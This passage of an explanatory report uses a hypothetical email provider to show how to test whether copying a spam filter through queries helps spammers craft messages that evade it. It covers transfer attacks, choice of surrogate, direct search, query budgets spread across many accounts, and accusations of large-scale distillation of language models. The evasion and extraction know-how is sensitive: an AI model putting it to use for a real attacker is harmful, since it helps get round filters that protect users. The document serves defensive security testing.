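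Two filters can also agree closely without any copying. If Fernmail's filter and a rival's filter are each correct on 99% of messages, they must agree on at least 98%, even if neither company has seen the other's product. To judge how much of a copy's agreement with the original comes from copying, the engineers therefore need to compare it with an independent model's agreement.

Measuring agreement separately for each class requires enough malicious mail. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about 20 malicious ones. If the copy agreed with the filter on 17 of them, the measured agreement would be 85%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. With 500 malicious messages and the same agreement rate, the margin would be about three points. Fernmail should therefore collect extra malicious mail for this part of the test.

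Even agreement on malicious mail can overstate how close the copy is, since much of that mail is so obvious that any filter would block it. Evasion happens near the decision boundary, where a small change to a message changes the filter's decision. Fernmail's engineers can read the filter's scores, so they can select messages that score just above or below the threshold and measure agreement on those. They can also take the 200 fake invoices from their earlier tests, reword each one in small steps, and compare the copy and the filter on every version. The reworded invoices are closer to what a spammer would submit.

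Low agreement is expected near the boundary, where messages are hardest to classify. Random guessing between the two labels would match the filter half the time, but the best comparison is again an independent model. *CITED* (2026) studied how to distinguish stolen models from independently built ones. The models were networks that classify points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Stolen and independent models became easier to tell apart as the researchers made the classes more unbalanced. They connect this with earlier findings that independent models trained on unbalanced data draw very different boundaries, while extracted copies stay close to the target's. If the same holds for email, extraction could give a spammer an advantage that overall agreement would barely show.

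Everyday inputs can also leave parts of a model untested. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use a model's explanations of its decisions, gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. A copy can agree with the tree on all the usual test data and still lack branches that those data never reach. Some researchers therefore also test on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. This is less suitable for email, since nobody would send random strings of words, but the reworded invoices serve a similar purpose.

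### The choices that change the result

The result of an extraction test depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker know. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their review by the attacker's data, the detail of the target's answers, and whether the copy had the same architecture as the target, which gave 24 possible combinations. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11. They argue that results can only be compared fairly within a combination, so a published figure of 90% agreement is little evidence about Fernmail unless the attacker in that study had similar advantages to an attacker targeting Fernmail.

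#### What the target returns

A target might return only its decision, the decision with a score, the scores for several likely categories, or the scores for every category. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that a score carries more information per query than a decision, although an attacker who sees only decisions can sometimes compensate with more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from earlier work that scores produce better copies than decisions alone, and that explanations produce better copies than scores.

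Hiding only some of the scores may not make a model much harder to copy. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 1,000 categories that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. With about 130,000 queries, a copy trained on all the scores reached 84.18% agreement with the original, on a loose measure that considers the top five categories. A copy trained on only the five highest scores reached 84.52%.

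A model of the same design, trained on the same pictures with their public labels and no queries to the target, reached 82.95%. Extraction therefore added only one or two percentage points. Without this control, 84% would have looked like a successful extraction.

#### What data the attacker has

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish attackers by whether they have data from the same source as the target's training data, different data on the same subject, unrelated data, or no real data. At Fernmail, these attackers might use leaked customer mail, public business email, newspaper articles and computer-generated text, respectively.

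Gaps in the attacker's data can make the copy match the target less closely. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of extraction on tabular data, tested attackers with examples from only some of the target's classes. When the attacker had 11 of 17 classes in one dataset and 7 of 10 in another, agreement fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points. With 6 classes in the first and 4 in the second, it fell by 20.2 points. A spammer with a lot of spam but few genuine invoices might have similar trouble, although the study didn't involve email.

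An attacker may not need to copy the whole model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which the attacker copied an image classifier's behaviour on only some of its classes. With the same number of queries, the partial copy scored higher than a full one. A spammer interested only in fake invoices could use every query to learn how the filter treats invoices. Fernmail should test such a specialised copy, even though it would do badly on general mail.

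#### Architecture and starting point

Fernmail's engineers know their filter's architecture and may reuse it for the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues say the copy should have a different architecture if the attacker wouldn't know the target's.

The engineers also have to decide whether to train the copy from scratch or start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of other data. A spammer could download a free language model that already handles English well and train it further on the filter's answers. This can considerably improve the copy for the same number of queries. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not say whether the copy started from a pretrained model, so their query counts may understate how many queries an attacker would need when starting from scratch.

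#### How many queries the attacker can make

Jagielski and colleagues measured how agreement grows with the number of queries. In one version, the attacker trained only on the images it had sent to the target. In the other, it also used the rest of the target's training images, without their labels and without querying the target about them.

| Images | Training data for the copy | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
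|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Queried images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| House numbers | Queried and unlabelled images | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Queried images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Queried and unlabelled images | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

The attacker made a closer copy using 250 queries and the unlabelled images than using 4,000 queries without them. Even if Fernmail cut the spammer's queries to a sixteenth, a spammer with enough suitable mail could still make as good a copy. But the attacker in this experiment had the target's own training images, which most outsiders couldn't get.

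Plotting agreement against the number of queries is more informative than reporting a single result. *SoK* recommends this plot, along with a comparison of how many queries each method needs to reach the same agreement. Fernmail could build copies with 250, 1,000 and 4,000 messages and measure each copy's agreement on blocked mail and on mail near the boundary. If the curve is flat after 1,000, a limit of 4,000 messages does nothing to prevent this kind of copying.

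Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, with many between 10,000 and 50,000. Attackers with no real data often needed millions, or at least 100 queries per example in the target's training set. But a survey of practitioners that the review cites found that outsiders could not query most deployed models at all, and that some systems allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, however, so a tester can't assume that a system is protected because published attacks need many queries.

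To find out which of these choices matters most, the engineers should change one at a time. Suppose one copy starts from a pretrained model and is trained on scores and leaked mail, while another starts from scratch and is trained on decisions and public mail. The first might be a much closer copy, but because all three choices differ, the comparison would not show whether hiding the scores is worthwhile.

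### Copying at scale in 2026

The strongest recent evidence that companies copy models through their answers comes from language models, where developers call the technique distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

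In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the US developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The main targets were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

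In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account, and said that together the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory appears to contain at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic only released that model in September 2025.

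China rejected the accusations the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called them "baseless and without legal basis", described distillation as common practice, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

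The ministry's point about common practice has some support. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a commentary by a researcher who builds open models, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese ones. But anyone was free to download those Chinese models, whereas the American companies say the use of theirs broke their terms of service.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes a separate attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempt involved 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users and that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

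All these accusations concern copying a model's abilities, which is closest to the goal of task accuracy. A company that wants a good coding model has no reason to reproduce Claude's mistakes. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI says it worries that a copy could gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. None of this is evidence that anyone used a copy to prepare inputs that would evade the original.

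The engineers should base the query budget on how many accounts a spammer could open, as well as how many messages each account can send. Anthropic's figures for the campaigns work out at an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would look modest for any one customer. Fernmail's test accounts are free, so a spammer could send 5,000 test messages by opening 50 accounts and sending 100 from each.

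## Measuring whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the original

A copy of Fernmail's filter is useful to a spammer only if messages that fool the copy also fool the real filter. The transfer rate is the share of inputs prepared on a surrogate (here, the copy) that also fool the target (the real filter). To measure it, Fernmail's engineers can take their 200 fake invoices, reword each one until it passes the copy, and run the reworded invoices through a frozen version of the real filter.

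Suppose the engineers get 160 of the 200 invoices past the copy, and 48 of those also pass the filter. The transfer rate is 30% (48 of 160), but the spammer's overall success rate is only 24% (48 of 200). Papers report both figures under similar names, so the engineers should give the counts. They should also start only with invoices that the filter blocks when unaltered, or they will count the filter's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

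Large changes can inflate the transfer rate too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a big enough change can spoil an image so badly that many models misclassify it, even if they share no weakness. They guard against this by allowing only small changes, or by counting an attack as successful only if the target gives one particular wrong answer. The second option doesn't help with a spam filter, which has only one possible wrong answer for each message. Fernmail could instead compare its results with those from changing the same number of words at random. If 12 of the 200 invoices pass after random rewording, using the copy to choose which words to change accounts for about 36 of the 48 successes.

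### Why a change that fools one model can fool another

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2019) explains transfer with a short calculation. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. An attacker with white-box access can follow the target's gradient, g. An attacker with only a surrogate has to follow the surrogate's gradient and hope it points in a similar direction.

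If the attacker changes the input by a length e along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

e × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the change makes the target more confident in the correct answer.

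Suppose e is 0.5, the target's gradient has size 2, and the cosine is 0.3. Then the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. With full access the cosine would be 1, and a change of the same size would raise the loss by 1.0.

Whether a 0.3 rise in loss is enough to get an input past the filter depends on the input's original score. Demontis and colleagues define the loss so that a rise of 0.3 lowers the malicious score by 0.3. An invoice that Fernmail's filter originally scored 0.2 above the threshold would get through. One scored 0.8 above it would still be blocked, although an attacker with full access to the filter could get it through. The same surrogate can therefore have a high transfer rate on borderline messages and a low one on blatant spam.

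The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant along the change, which is reasonable for small changes or smooth models. It also assumes that the attacker can adjust every feature a little, as with the pixels of an image. A spammer is more likely to change a few words completely, choosing those with the largest gradients on the copy. Suppose the best words to add according to the copy are "remittance", "quarterly" and "ledger", but adding them lowers the real filter's score by only 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.5. An attacker who could read the filter's parameters might have found three words that lower the score by 1.2.

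The size of the gradient depends only on the target, so it limits every attacker, whatever surrogate they use. It tends to be smaller in simpler models, meaning ones whose training stops them from fitting the data too closely. Demontis and colleagues attacked models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. With full access and changes of length 1, they raised the error of a complex linear support vector machine to 96%, but raised a simple version's error to only 19%.

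Another factor in their analysis is how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. To measure this, a tester trains the surrogate several times on different samples of similar data and calculates the variance of its loss on the same input. If the variance is high, an input that fools one version of the surrogate may depend on a quirk of that version's training data that the target doesn't share.

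Simple surrogates vary less, and they were better for preparing attacks in the digit experiment. Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, without querying the targets. They allowed changes of length 2, enough to shift every pixel by about 7% of its range. The table gives the twelve targets' average error on the altered images. On unaltered images, their error was between 1% and 3%.

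| Type of surrogate | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

Even a linear support vector machine trained on a fifth of the data produced an average error of 64%. An attacker in this experiment therefore needed only about 1,200 images similar to the target's training data and did not have to query the target.

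The result suggests that the copy with the highest agreement may not be the best one for preparing attacks, although these surrogates were not copies. A complex copy might match Fernmail's filter on more messages than a simple one but have a more erratic gradient. The engineers should train a simple and a complex copy on the same answers and measure the transfer rate of each.

Low agreement is not a reliable sign of safety either. Random forests were hard to copy in an experiment described earlier, which left open whether a poor copy could still help an attacker. Demontis and colleagues found that, for the digits, the attacker didn't need a copy. Changes of length 1, prepared on other types of model, raised the error of random forests to between 43% and 54%, while the error of the neural networks stayed at or below 14%. The forests relied on very fine thresholds. For example, one tree checked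 whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Random forests were much harder to fool when the task was to detect Android malware. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app, such as permissions or web addresses, but could not remove any because that might break the malware. With so few changes, the attacker was unlikely to affect every tree in the forest. A transfer rate for images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly, may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for email.

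### Experiments that copied a model and then attacked it

Demontis and colleagues used independently trained surrogates, but other researchers have carried out both extraction and evasion. Papernot and colleagues (2017) copied image classifiers that companies hosted online, Wallace and colleagues (2020) copied translation services, and He and colleagues (2021) copied text classifiers. All three teams then used their copies to prepare inputs that fooled the originals. Their results show that extraction can lead to evasion, but hosted services change, so the reported success rates may not reflect today's risk.

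Later work tested how well such results hold under other conditions. Mao and colleagues (2022) ran transfer attacks against commercial vision services and found that simple surrogates did not necessarily do better, unlike in the experiment with digits. Others changed how the target was trained. In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs with correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to resist such changes. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, report that Papernot and colleagues had already tried their attack on models trained this way. If the training used only small changes, the attacker could get around it by doubling the size of the change, but training with larger changes gave better protection.

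Djilani and colleagues then tested more recent attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, usually written as 4/255. Eight of nine transfer attacks succeeded on more than 40% of photographs against a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, but none succeeded on more than 3% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The surrogate was a standard model in both cases. A published transfer rate can therefore be badly wrong for a target with the same architecture but different training.

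An attacker might also copy one company's model to attack another's. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, trained a small network to imitate two larger image classifiers, then used it to attack a third classifier not used in the training. Inputs prepared on the small network fooled the third classifier 95% of the time, compared with 96% for inputs prepared on the two larger models together. They also took a sixth of the time to prepare. The study was small and had a single target. It also allowed large changes to the images, averaging about 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so both success rates may partly reflect images too damaged to classify correctly. If the approach works for email, a spammer could practise on copies of other companies' filters.

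The larger transfer studies use independent surrogates, which were trained on public data without querying the target. Inputs prepared on an extracted copy might fool the target more often. Fernmail can again use an independent surrogate as the control, this time preparing the same 200 invoices on it and on the copy.

Suppose 48 of the invoices prepared on the copy pass the filter, compared with 40 of those prepared on the independent surrogate. The difference of eight may be luck. If 34 invoices pass with both surrogates, then 14 pass only with the copy and 6 pass only with the independent surrogate. If the two surrogates were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. The engineers would need to test more invoices before concluding that extraction helped.

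### Predicting transfer without trying every surrogate

Fernmail's engineers could build dozens of surrogates, but preparing 200 invoices on each would take a long time. Demontis and colleagues' formula suggests a shortcut that requires no attack. For each surrogate, the engineers can average the cosine between its gradient and the target's over a set of unaltered inputs. A spammer can't do this because they have only the surrogate's gradient.

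Demontis and colleagues tested the shortcut by comparing this average with the ratio of the error caused by the transfer attack to the error caused by the white-box attack. The correlation was 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android malware. The cosine is therefore good for ranking surrogates, but it can't give the transfer rate, which also depends on the size of the target's gradient.

The cosines also show that knowing the target's architecture may help an attacker little. When Demontis and colleagues trained two complex linear support vector machines with identical settings on different samples of digits, the average cosine between the models' gradients was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two simple ones.

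Some systems have no useful gradient, or involve random steps that make the gradient unstable. For these, Wang and colleagues propose comparing sensitivity maps instead of gradients. For an ordinary classifier, they mark each colour value of each pixel as +1 if a small increase would noticeably raise the loss, −1 if it would noticeably lower the loss, and 0 if it would have little effect. They then calculate the cosine between two models' maps. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, they make small random changes to the image and record which parts of the cleaned version change.

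Among the classifiers tested, pairs of adversarially trained models had similar maps. Attacks also transferred between these models more than between other pairs, relative to how easily an attacker with full access could fool each target. This comparison used input changes of at most 4/255.

Attacks can still transfer between models whose maps differ. The standard classifiers' maps had almost nothing in common, yet an attack designed to transfer, prepared on a standard ResNet-50, fooled three other standard classifiers on an average of 71.9% of images when it could make changes of up to 16/255, and 14.3% at 4/255. A tester who had looked only at the maps might not have tried the ResNet-50 as a surrogate.

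Architecture is also an unreliable guide to whether attacks will transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found strong transfer between close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of the DenseNet image classifier. But when Wang and colleagues used a basic gradient attack, images prepared on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Images prepared on the adversarially trained model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. The two models had the same architecture, so the difference in training must have mattered more.

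The target's resistance to white-box attacks is another possible predictor. Djilani and colleagues compared nine defended models and found that the better a model resisted a strong white-box attack, the better it generally resisted black-box attacks, although the differences levelled off among the best four. One clear exception ranked second against the white-box attack but did worse against several transfer attacks than models ranked well below it. It combined an adversarially trained model with a standard one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard part was vulnerable because it resembled the surrogates.

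Klause and Bunzel (2025) looked for a link between transfer and the similarity of networks' internal responses. Cox and Bunzel (2025) proposed estimating the risk with a few surrogates, some chosen to be unlike the target. Fernmail could use this idea to check its own ranking. If it ranks 30 surrogates by cosine, it might run the full test on the top five and on five chosen at random from the rest. If inputs made with any of the random five transfer as well as those made with the top five, the ranking isn't good enough to justify skipping the other surrogates.

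### Whether a robust surrogate is better

A model that has had adversarial training is called robust. Anyone can download robust image classifiers, so researchers have asked whether they make better surrogates than standard ones. Their answers appear to conflict.

Awad and colleagues tested eight surrogates against sixteen targets, half of each robust and half standard, with changes of up to 16/255, and concluded that robust models are better surrogates in general. Djilani and colleagues compared a robust and a standard surrogate of the same architecture and found that each was better against targets of its own kind. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on 181 models and reached the same conclusion as Djilani and colleagues.

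The studies measured success differently, so only the two figures within each cell of this table can be compared with each other. In the results from Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Study | Largest change | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | Robust surrogates better (target accuracy 26.58%, against 32.88%) | Robust surrogates better (target accuracy 13.16%, against 48.09%) |
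| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | Standard surrogates better by 35.19 percentage points | Robust surrogates better by 6.42 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, small images | 8/255 | Standard surrogates better (error up 71.43 points, against 20.85) | Robust surrogates better (error up 9.00 points, against 2.54) |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | Standard surrogates better (error up 33.21 points, against 8.16) | Robust surrogates better (error up 4.22 points, against 1.70) |

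All three studies found that a robust surrogate works better than a standard one against a robust target. Their results differ only for standard targets, where the one study that found robust surrogates better also allowed the largest changes to the inputs.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that transfer depends on the size of the change to the image. With changes of 16/255, a basic gradient attack prepared on one robust model fooled standard classifiers on an average of 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% when the attack was prepared on a standard ResNet-50. At 4/255, they found only weak transfer from robust models to standard ones. They warn that the high figure may partly reflect damage to the images rather than a weakness the models share.

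The strength of the adversarial training could also explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models to resist changes of only 2/255. Djilani and colleagues chose much more robust models and note that other researchers had studied mildly robust ones separately. None of these studies compared mildly and strongly robust surrogates at both 4/255 and 16/255 with the same attack, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

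Awad and colleagues' results for robust targets also need some adjustment, because their accuracy figures for altered images include images that the target already got wrong. Their 36 robust models correctly classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images. The accuracy of 48.09% on images prepared with standard surrogates may therefore reflect a fairly small drop, but the fall to 13.16% with robust surrogates is too large to explain this way.

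Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether, among robust surrogates, the most robust ones transfer best. They reported no correlation across ten surrogates chosen to cover the full range of robustness. This doesn't contradict the finding that robust surrogates are better against robust targets, because all ten were robust. But the evidence is weak, because a test with only ten surrogates could easily miss a moderate relationship. The correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with ten surrogates a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

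An attack can change the surrogate. LGV, for example, trains the surrogate further before preparing any inputs. On the small images, it raised the error of standard targets by 89.50 points even when it started from the most robust surrogate. Fenaux et al. and Djilani et al. both suspect that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness. A tester should therefore record which model each attack started from and how the attack modified it.

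Fernmail knows whether it trained its filter on reworded spam, but a spammer may not. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what a defender gains by keeping this secret. In their calculations, disclosing it raised the attacker's expected success by at most 1.04 percentage points and made no difference in 7 of 18 cases. Fernmail should assume that a spammer will try surrogates trained both with and without reworded spam.

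The engineers could therefore train one surrogate on ordinary mail and another on ordinary mail plus correctly labelled reworded spam, each in a simple and a complex version. They should measure transfer at several levels of rewording, for example three, six and twelve changed words, because the best surrogate may depend on how many words change. The messages must still meet Fernmail's rules for a feasible invoice.

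With four surrogates and three limits, one combination is likely to look good by luck. The engineers can avoid this bias by choosing the best surrogate on 100 of the invoices and reporting its transfer rate on the other 100. A spammer could make the same choice only by using part of the query budget to test messages prepared on each surrogate.

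## Comparing the copied-model route with attacks that need no copy

If 48 of Fernmail's 200 fake invoices get past the filter after being reworded with the help of a copy, the copy may have contributed little. Some of those invoices might have passed after almost any rewording. A spammer who used the same number of test messages to look for gaps in the real filter might have delivered more. To learn whether extraction made evasion feasible, the engineers need to repeat the test without the copy.

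### What to compare the copy with

They need four control conditions, because there are four other explanations for a successful invoice:

- *Unaltered invoices.* If some of these pass, the filter was missing them anyway. The engineers chose invoices that the filter blocks, so a frozen filter should let none through, but a live one may have changed since they chose them.
- *Random changes of the same size.* If these work as well, the copy did not help to choose the changes.
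- *An independent surrogate*, such as a public spam filter or one trained on public mail. If invoices prepared on it pass as often, the spammer had no need to query Fernmail's filter to build a copy.
- *Direct search with the same total query budget.* If this delivers as many invoices, the spammer could have skipped the copy and spent the test messages on the invoices themselves.

Random changes can be surprisingly effective. Suya, Suri and colleagues report an example in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers. One direct attack begins by adding random noise to the image, before it has had any feedback from the target. That first attempt fooled a standard classifier on about 35% of the images it had previously labelled correctly.

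The last control is the easiest to get wrong. Fernmail's assumed spammer has 5,000 test messages for the whole path, so a direct search should get all 5,000, and not just the 1,000 left over after building a copy. The other routes should also get to spend whatever they have left. Suppose the results look like this:

| Route | Messages used to build the surrogate | Messages used to try prepared invoices | Messages left for direct search | Invoices delivered |
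|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search only | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 30 |
| Independent surrogate, then direct search | 0 | 200 | 4,800 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Copy, then direct search | 4,000 | 160 | 840 | 48 + 3 = 51 |

The copy does better than direct search alone, and invoices prepared on it pass more often than those prepared on the independent surrogate. But a spammer who has an independent surrogate would do better to use the 4,000 messages in the direct search than to build a copy with them. Extraction is better only if the spammer can't get a suitable surrogate elsewhere.

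An experiment by Suya and colleagues shows how much a comparison can change when both attacks can use the same resources. An earlier study had introduced an attack that used four surrogate models to guide its queries, and compared it with an older direct search that used none. Suya and colleagues gave the older search the surrogates too. They first tried images prepared on the surrogates, then ran the direct search only on the images that failed.

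| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Older direct search, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| Newer attack, with surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Older direct search, with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The newer attack had looked better because only it had surrogates. These surrogates were public models that cost no queries to build, so the experiment doesn't show that extraction pays. It does suggest how to calculate when extraction would pay. If a copy costs B queries to build and reduces the queries needed per input from d to c, the attacker recovers the cost after

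n = B / (d − c)

inputs. If a copy costing 4,000 queries saved as much as these surrogates did, n would be 4,000 / (2,317 − 117), or about 1.8, and the copy would pay for itself on the second image. A spammer with one invoice to send might still prefer to search directly.

### Why evading a filter can take fewer queries than copying it

Direct search also has theoretical support. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson and colleagues studied filters for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters are the simplest case, since both of their regions are convex. They proved that an attacker can evade such a filter with close to the smallest possible change to an input, without learning the filter's whole boundary. The number of queries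 needed is polynomial in the number of features, provided the size of a change is measured as the sum of the changes to the features.

When the blocked region is convex, an attacker can search for the minimum cost of evasion by changing one feature at a time. With d features, there are 2d such changes, since each feature can be raised or lowered. Suppose the attacker tries all 2d changes at cost c. If the filter blocks every one, it must also block any lower-cost change, even one that alters many features, because the resulting input lies between those 2d points. Evasion therefore costs more than c. If one of the changes passes, the attacker has an evading input at cost c. The attacker can then repeat the test at a higher cost in the first case or a lower cost in the second, and so close in on the minimum.

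Suppose a filter has 20 features and the attacker knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 64. Halving this range on a logarithmic scale six times brings the attacker within 10% of the minimum. Each step takes at most 40 queries, so the search takes at most 240.

Learning the exact boundary of the same filter could take far more queries. Suppose the blocked region is a 20-dimensional cube centred on the attacker's original input, and any of its corners may be slightly cut off. Checking one corner gives no information about the others, so the attacker would need over a million queries to check all 2²⁰ corners. But the smallest change that gets the input out of the cube goes straight through a face, so an attacker who only wants to evade the filter can ignore the corners.

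These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for email. The attacker must be able to query any combination of feature values, and the filter must not change during the search. The results also depend on how distance from the original input is measured. With straight-line distance, 40 blocked points at distance c would rule out only evasions closer than c/√20, or about 0.22c. A spammer also can't add half a word, and the messages Fernmail blocks may not form a convex region.

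The comparison with exact copying also somewhat overstates how hard extraction is, because an attacker can use a rough copy to prepare inputs. Fernmail therefore can't use the theory to determine which route takes less effort against its own filter.

### Close copies of antivirus products

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) tried both routes on three published malware detection models and four unnamed leading antivirus products. To build a copy of each product, they used at most 4,000 scans and recorded only whether the product flagged each file as malicious.

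The researchers also trained their best copies of the antivirus products on a large public collection of labelled files, without submitting those files to the products. The table compares these copies with networks of the same basic design trained without the public collection.

| Product | Agreement, scans and public data | Agreement, scans only |
|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 97.37% | 78.55% |
| AV2 | 99.00% | 82.38% |
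| AV3 | 98.58% | 82.79% |
| AV4 | 96.93% | 78.82% |

Without the public data, other types of copy did better than the one in the second column, though none matched the first column. The agreement figures don't include a network trained on the public data alone, so they don't show how much the 4,000 scans contributed. The scans may have contributed less than 99% agreement suggests, since accurate detectors agree closely even without copying, and AV2 was correct on 99.94% of the test files.

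Rigaki and Garcia then used their copies to prepare malware. Against two of the published models, one type of copy achieved evasion rates of 35% to 70%, while the type that had best matched the antivirus products achieved 35% to 50%. Against AV1 and AV3, most copies exceeded 40% with one of the two preparation methods tested. None did very well against AV2 or AV4, even though Rigaki and Garcia had copied AV2 most closely. A tester who measured only agreement would have picked AV2 as the product most at risk from this path.

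Malware prepared directly on the targets evaded them more often than malware prepared on the copies. Rigaki and Garcia give two main reasons why an attacker might still choose a copy. Scanning many files with a real antivirus product is slow, and a product connected to the internet can easily detect what the attacker is doing. An attacker can use a copy as often as necessary without either problem. The copy also provides a score for each file, which the antivirus products don't reveal, and the attacker can use the score during a search to check whether a change helped.

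The comparison also depends on how many files the attacker wants to prepare. One of the preparation methods takes 210 queries per file. An attacker using it directly on an antivirus product could prepare 19 files with 4,000 scans, and would need 210,000 scans to prepare 1,000. An attacker who uses the 4,000 scans to build a copy can prepare any number of files on it, with only one more scan to check each. The copy can therefore produce more evasive files for the same number of scans, even if direct search has a higher success rate. Fernmail should report both the share of invoices that pass by each route and how many get through for a fixed number of scans.

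### Dividing queries between copying and evasion

So far Fernmail's spammer has used a fixed 4,000 messages to train the copy before trying any invoices. A real attacker could stop training earlier or return to it later, so a test with a single fixed split may understate the risk.

Training the copy on more messages usually improves the transfer rate but leaves fewer messages for the attack. Suppose a spammer has thousands of invoices to deliver and can send 5,000 messages. If a copy trained on 4,000 of them has a 30% transfer rate, the remaining 1,000 deliver 300 invoices. If a copy trained on 2,000 has a 25% transfer rate, the remaining 3,000 deliver 750.

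Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021), in *AMEBA*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. Here there are two options, and each uses one query:

- *Train*: get the target's answer for a new input and retrain the surrogate with it. This counts as a success if the surrogate becomes better at predicting the target's answers, as measured by cross-validation, which tests it on answers held out of training.
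- *Attack*: send the target an altered input that already fools the surrogate. This counts as a success if it fools the target too.

For each option a, the method keeps a count of successes, S, and failures, F, both starting at 1. Before each query it draws an estimate of each option's chance of success,

θ̂ₐ ~ Beta(Sₐ, Fₐ)

and chooses the option with the higher estimate. The Beta distribution here represents uncertainty about a probability, and it narrows as evidence accumulates. For example, after 12 successes in 20 attacks, the distribution for *Attack* is Beta(13, 9), with an average of 0.59. After 3 successes in 10 rounds of training, the distribution for *Train* is Beta(4, 8), with an average of 0.33. The method will usually attack next, but because the estimates are random draws, it will sometimes train instead. This procedure is called Thompson sampling.

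The standard version of the problem assumes that each option's odds stay the same. Here, training changes the odds of both options, as Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence that the method works comes from their experiments.

The attacker had 1,000 queries, 100 of which were used to train an initial surrogate. AMEBA was compared with 15 fixed splits that used between 100 and 800 queries for training. The table shows how many evasions succeeded with AMEBA and with the best of those splits. The targets were random forests, and the changes to the inputs were the smaller of the two sizes tested.

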